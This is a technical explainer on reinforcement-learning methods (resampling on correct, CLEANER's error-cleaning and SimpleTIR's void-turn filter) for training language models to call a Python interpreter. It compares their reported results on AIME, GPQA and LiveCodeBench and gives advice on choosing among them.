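Outcome reward reinforces failed calls when the attempt's final answer is correct. In the plain GRPO runs by Shang and colleagues, the error rate of calls in correct attempts levelled off at 10–15%. They responded by changing how they selected attempts for training instead of the reward.

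### Preferring correct attempts with fewer errors

Their method is called resampling on correct:

1. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, twice as many as the update needs.
2. The software keeps half of the wrong attempts, chosen at random, so the model still learns from many kinds of failure.
3. It gives each correct attempt a penalty score for failed calls and faulty formatting.
4. It keeps half of the correct attempts, and those with lower scores have a better chance.
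5. GRPO updates the model on the 16 remaining attempts, with the usual reward of 1 or 0.

The error part of the score is the number of failed calls divided by the number of calls. An attempt without calls gets 0.5. The chance of selection is inversely proportional to the total score, which gives these relative weights when the formatting is clean:

| Correct attempt | Error score | Relative weight |
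| --- | --- | --- |
| One of four calls failed | 0.25 | 4 |
| No calls | 0.5 | 2 |
| Three of four calls failed | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Every call failed | 1 | 1 |

An attempt in which every call ran without error scores 0, so the software has to treat it as a special case or add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Extra answer blocks add to the score. For example, three answer blocks in four turns add (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

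The software keeps half of the correct attempts and half of the incorrect ones, so the share of correct attempts hardly changes, and neither do the advantages. If 20 of 32 attempts are correct, about ten of the 16 it keeps are correct. The method changes which correct attempts get credit. It has little effect on the hardest problems, because when only one attempt is correct, the software keeps it no matter how many of its interpreter calls crashed.

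The score of 0.5 for text-only attempts, meant to encourage tool use, discourages it when most calls fail. Suppose 16 of the 32 attempts are correct, eight in text and eight with four calls each. If one call in four fails, about five of the eight correct attempts that the software keeps will use code. If three in four fail, only about 3.4 will. The software still picks the incorrect attempts at random, so in the second case training penalizes code use as much as it would without resampling but reinforces it less. Resampling could therefore make a model whose code mostly crashes abandon the interpreter sooner.

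Shang and colleagues compared resampling with ordinary GRPO, which made 16 attempts per problem and used all of them. Resampling gave higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 throughout the 300 steps, with shorter answers. The error rate in correct attempts also kept falling instead of levelling off. However, the resampling run generated twice as many attempts, so it's unclear whether ordinary GRPO would have done as well with the same computation.

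They also tried dropping attempts that hit the length limit, reasoning that a sound attempt shouldn't be penalized for being long. The share of overlong attempts then rose, possibly because many of them were repetitive and the model was no longer penalized for repeating itself. Resampling didn't prevent the run from collapsing after step 510. Raising the sampling temperature, allowing longer answers, loosening the clipping and resetting the optimizer all failed to fix the collapse, and they suspect the model had reached the limit of its capacity.

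### Removing errors from the history

Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, object to the cost of drawing twice as many attempts. They put the generation of attempts at more than 80% of the running time in this kind of training. At 80%, doubling it makes each step 1.8 times as long. Their method edits attempts instead of discarding them:

1. When a call fails, the software saves the text that came before it.
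2. The model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times.
3. If a repair runs, the software measures how similar it is to the failed code, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.5, the software keeps the model's original reasoning and replaces only the code. Otherwise, it also replaces the reasoning with what the model wrote before the repair.
5. The failed code and the error message disappear, and the attempt continues as if the repaired code had come first.
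6. The software recalculates the probability of the repaired code after the cleaned text, because the model wrote it while looking at the error.

The similarity measure, which comes from Python's standard library, is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two programs. In the earlier example of a missing import, the failed program was `print(math.floor(1000 / 7))`, and the repair adds a line with `import math`. The similarity is 54/66 = 0.82, so the original reasoning stays.

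This measure can be misleading for short programs. If the model instead switches to `print(len(range(7, 1001, 7)))`, the similarity is still 0.54, although this program counts multiples rather than dividing. The cleaned attempt would then contain reasoning about division followed by code that doesn't divide.

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had a cold start and then 250 steps of reinforcement learning. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

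| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without tools | 64.0% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 19.8% |
| With tools | 66.7% | 59.4% | 56.9% | 26.6% |
| With cleaning, also used in the test | 72.7% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 26.8% |
| With cleaning, not used in the test | 72.1% | 64.6% | 59.8% | 26.6% |

The fourth row is a fairer comparison with ordinary training than the headline results in the third row, because its model gets no help with errors during the test. The learning rate also matters. With half the learning rate, ordinary training with tools reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, only 1.3 points below the cleaned model in the fourth row, though the cleaned model still led by about five points on AIME 2024. So cleaning probably helps, but by less than the headline results suggest.

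Cleaning can also help a run that has already gone wrong. Xu, Chen and Li switched cleaning on at step 200 of the ordinary run, when it averaged 0.6 failed calls per attempt. Failed calls became much rarer, and accuracy rose by 5.2 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 on AIME 2025. The model still didn't catch up with one that had used cleaning from the start.

They also tried to use the discarded errors by training the model to prefer each repair to the code that had failed. The model got slightly better at repairing code but no better at solving problems, and training sometimes collapsed later. They think this happened because many later failures came from bad reasoning, while the extra training penalized only the code.

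### Can the model still recover from errors?

If the training histories contain no errors, the model may not learn what to do after one. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, warns that keeping only successful histories can remove the interactions that teach a model to diagnose problems and adapt. Fission-GRPO does the opposite of CLEANER and trains the model from its own failed calls.

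Because of this risk, Xu, Chen and Li left 30% of attempts uncleaned when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 40.2% to 44.6%, but they report no run with every attempt cleaned, so it is unknown whether leaving 30% uncleaned helped.

The fourth row of the table is the best evidence against the objection. With cleaning switched off, the 4-billion-parameter model had to deal with its own errors, and it lost only 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 on AIME 2025. These small losses are reassuring about overall accuracy, but they are weak evidence about recovery, because a model whose code rarely fails has few errors to recover from. A direct test would insert the same failed calls into the histories of a model trained with cleaning and one trained without it, then count how often each goes on to a correct answer.

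Judging by the choice model, some loss in the ability to recover from errors would be acceptable. In its example, code broke even with text when 60% of calls ran without errors. If cleaning lowered the accuracy after a failure from 10% to 5%, the break-even rate would rise to 64%. Code would still beat text if cleaning also raised the execution success rate from 60% to 80%.

This objection applies less to resampling, because correct attempts with a few errors can still be selected and wrong attempts keep all their errors. Shang and colleagues trained a model this way, and in one transcript it repaired a crash in an algebra library, though a single transcript can't show how often it recovers.

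### Dropping attempts with void turns

Some runs fail more severely, with sudden jumps in the size of the updates. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Qwen2.5-7B trained to use Python over several turns without a cold start. In an online report two months earlier, Xue and colleagues showed that the share of answers containing code also became erratic in such runs.

One explanation for the problem is that the interpreter's output often looks unlike the text the model learned from. After reading it, the model becomes less predictable and sometimes writes tokens to which it assigns very low probability. The model then reads these tokens on the next turn, which makes the problem worse. In one attempt, the first turn looked normal, improbable passages appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense.

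Masking the interpreter's output doesn't prevent this, because the improbable tokens are the model's own. The update on such a token can be very large. For the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, the size of the gradient is proportional to

ratio × |advantage| × √(1 − 2*p* + Σ*p*ⱼ²)

Here *p* is the probability of the token the model chose, and the sum covers every possible token. The ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it.

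Suppose only two tokens are possible. The square root is 0.14 if the model chose a token with probability 0.9, and 1.41, ten times as large, if it chose one with probability 0.001. The ratio can have a much larger effect. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 between updates on the same batch, the ratio is 20. GRPO's usual clipping caps such a ratio in a correct attempt but not in a wrong one, so a few unlikely tokens in wrong attempts can dominate an update.

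When an attempt fails on a late turn, training also penalizes the good calls before it. Xue and colleagues argue that this pushes the model towards answering in a single turn, which is safer. This could cause interaction collapse even if no code crashes.

One remedy is to leave out of the update any attempt that contains a void turn, meaning a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Typical examples are half-written code, repetitive text and a response that stops too early. A complete program that crashes doesn't count as a void turn, so ordinary execution errors don't exclude an attempt.

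| Version, starting from Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the attempt | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Drop attempts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

The scores for the other versions are their best within 1,000 updates, and the full method may have trained for longer. Even so, a 24-point gap on AIME 2024 is hard to explain by training time alone. The fourth row suggests that ending a bad attempt early isn't enough if the model is still penalized for it.

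A cold start was still useful even with the filter. At 32 billion parameters, SimpleTIR scored 59.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 67.0% for Feng and colleagues' model, which used a cold start. But a language model classified 38.0% of SimpleTIR's correct answers as containing error correction, compared with 25.8% of theirs. Models can evidently still learn to repair code when void turns are dropped.

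This filter worked well, while Shang and colleagues' filter for overlong attempts backfired. The difference is surprising because both remove failures that the model might otherwise learn to avoid. Shang and colleagues' filter may have had little to fix because they started from a model with supervised training in the format, whose updates were already stable. A trainer who uses either filter should log the share of attempts it removes. If that share keeps rising, the model isn't learning to avoid the fault.

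### How the filter did in other hands

In *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model again with their own settings. SimpleTIR reached 33.3% on AIME 2024, below the original 50.5% but above the 10.6% of unfiltered training.

SimpleTIR's model also used the tool more, making between 1.4 and 2.0 calls per answer, depending on the test, compared with about 0.5 for the unfiltered model. The reported "valid code" rates are 99% for SimpleTIR's model and 54% for the unfiltered one. For the unfiltered model, this rate matches the number of calls per answer on every test (49.0% and 0.49 on AIME 2024, for example), so it is probably the share of answers with working code, not the share of calls that ran. If so, about half of the unfiltered model's answers had working code, compared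 with nearly all of SimpleTIR's.

SimpleTIR did worse in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it averaged 27.5% over six mathematics tests, below MT-GRPO without the filter (28.6%) and text-only training (28.3%). On the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 39.7%, almost the same as MT-GRPO's 39.9%. Differences of about a point could be chance, but the large gains from the original paper did not appear.

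The filter may have had less to fix. The software in that comparison capped the ratio at 3 in wrong attempts, which blocks one of the main causes of exploding updates. The models had also had instruction training, whereas Xue and colleagues started from models without it. Neither explanation has been tested. Still, SimpleTIR is unlikely to help much when updates are already stable.

Cao and colleagues also propose a filter that drops wrong attempts in which every interpreter call failed, along with problems on which all attempts were right or all were wrong. Adding it to unfiltered training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.6% to 29.2%, slightly less than SimpleTIR achieved.

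This filter can strongly change the comparison between code and text. In the choice model's example where half the calls run without error, code is 35% accurate and text is 40% accurate. Wrong attempts with a failed call make up 45% of all attempts with code. Removing them raises the measured accuracy of code to 64% (0.35/0.55), so training would favour code. This might give the model the practice it needs, but training would no longer penalise crashes in wrong attempts.

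Cao and colleagues describe their rule as removing attempts in which every interpreter call failed, but their formula removes any wrong attempt without a successful call. Read literally, that includes every wrong attempt that made no calls. The remaining text-only attempts would then all be correct, and the filter would push the model away from code. Applying the rule only to attempts with at least one call avoids this problem.

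### Choosing a method

| What the log shows | Method to try | Extra sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady code ratio and mostly working code, but errors persist in correct attempts | Resampling on correct | Twice as many attempts |
| Frequent crashes that the model can repair within a few tries | CLEANER | Up to three retries per crash |
| Sudden jumps in update size, and turns with neither code nor an answer | SimpleTIR | None, unless the trainer replaces dropped attempts |

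CLEANER's retries add less time than they seem to, because the model would often have tried again anyway. In testing, the same mechanism lengthened the run from 106 to 115 minutes. SimpleTIR needs no additional attempts, but it drops some, which leaves fewer to learn from. If it drops a fifth, the trainer has to generate 25% more to keep the update the same size.

When a model is using the interpreter less because its code crashes, CLEANER looks like the most suitable of the three methods, since it lets an attempt continue after a crash without the error in its history. Nobody appears to have tested it on a run with a falling code ratio. Resampling is a poor choice at that stage because it favors text-only attempts over those with mostly failed calls. Once the model has almost stopped writing code, none of these methods can do much, because they can only select or repair calls that the model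 makes.

With any selection or cleaning method, the trainer should compute the code ratio and the execution success rate from the original attempts. After selection or cleaning, these figures can look good even while the model is getting worse.
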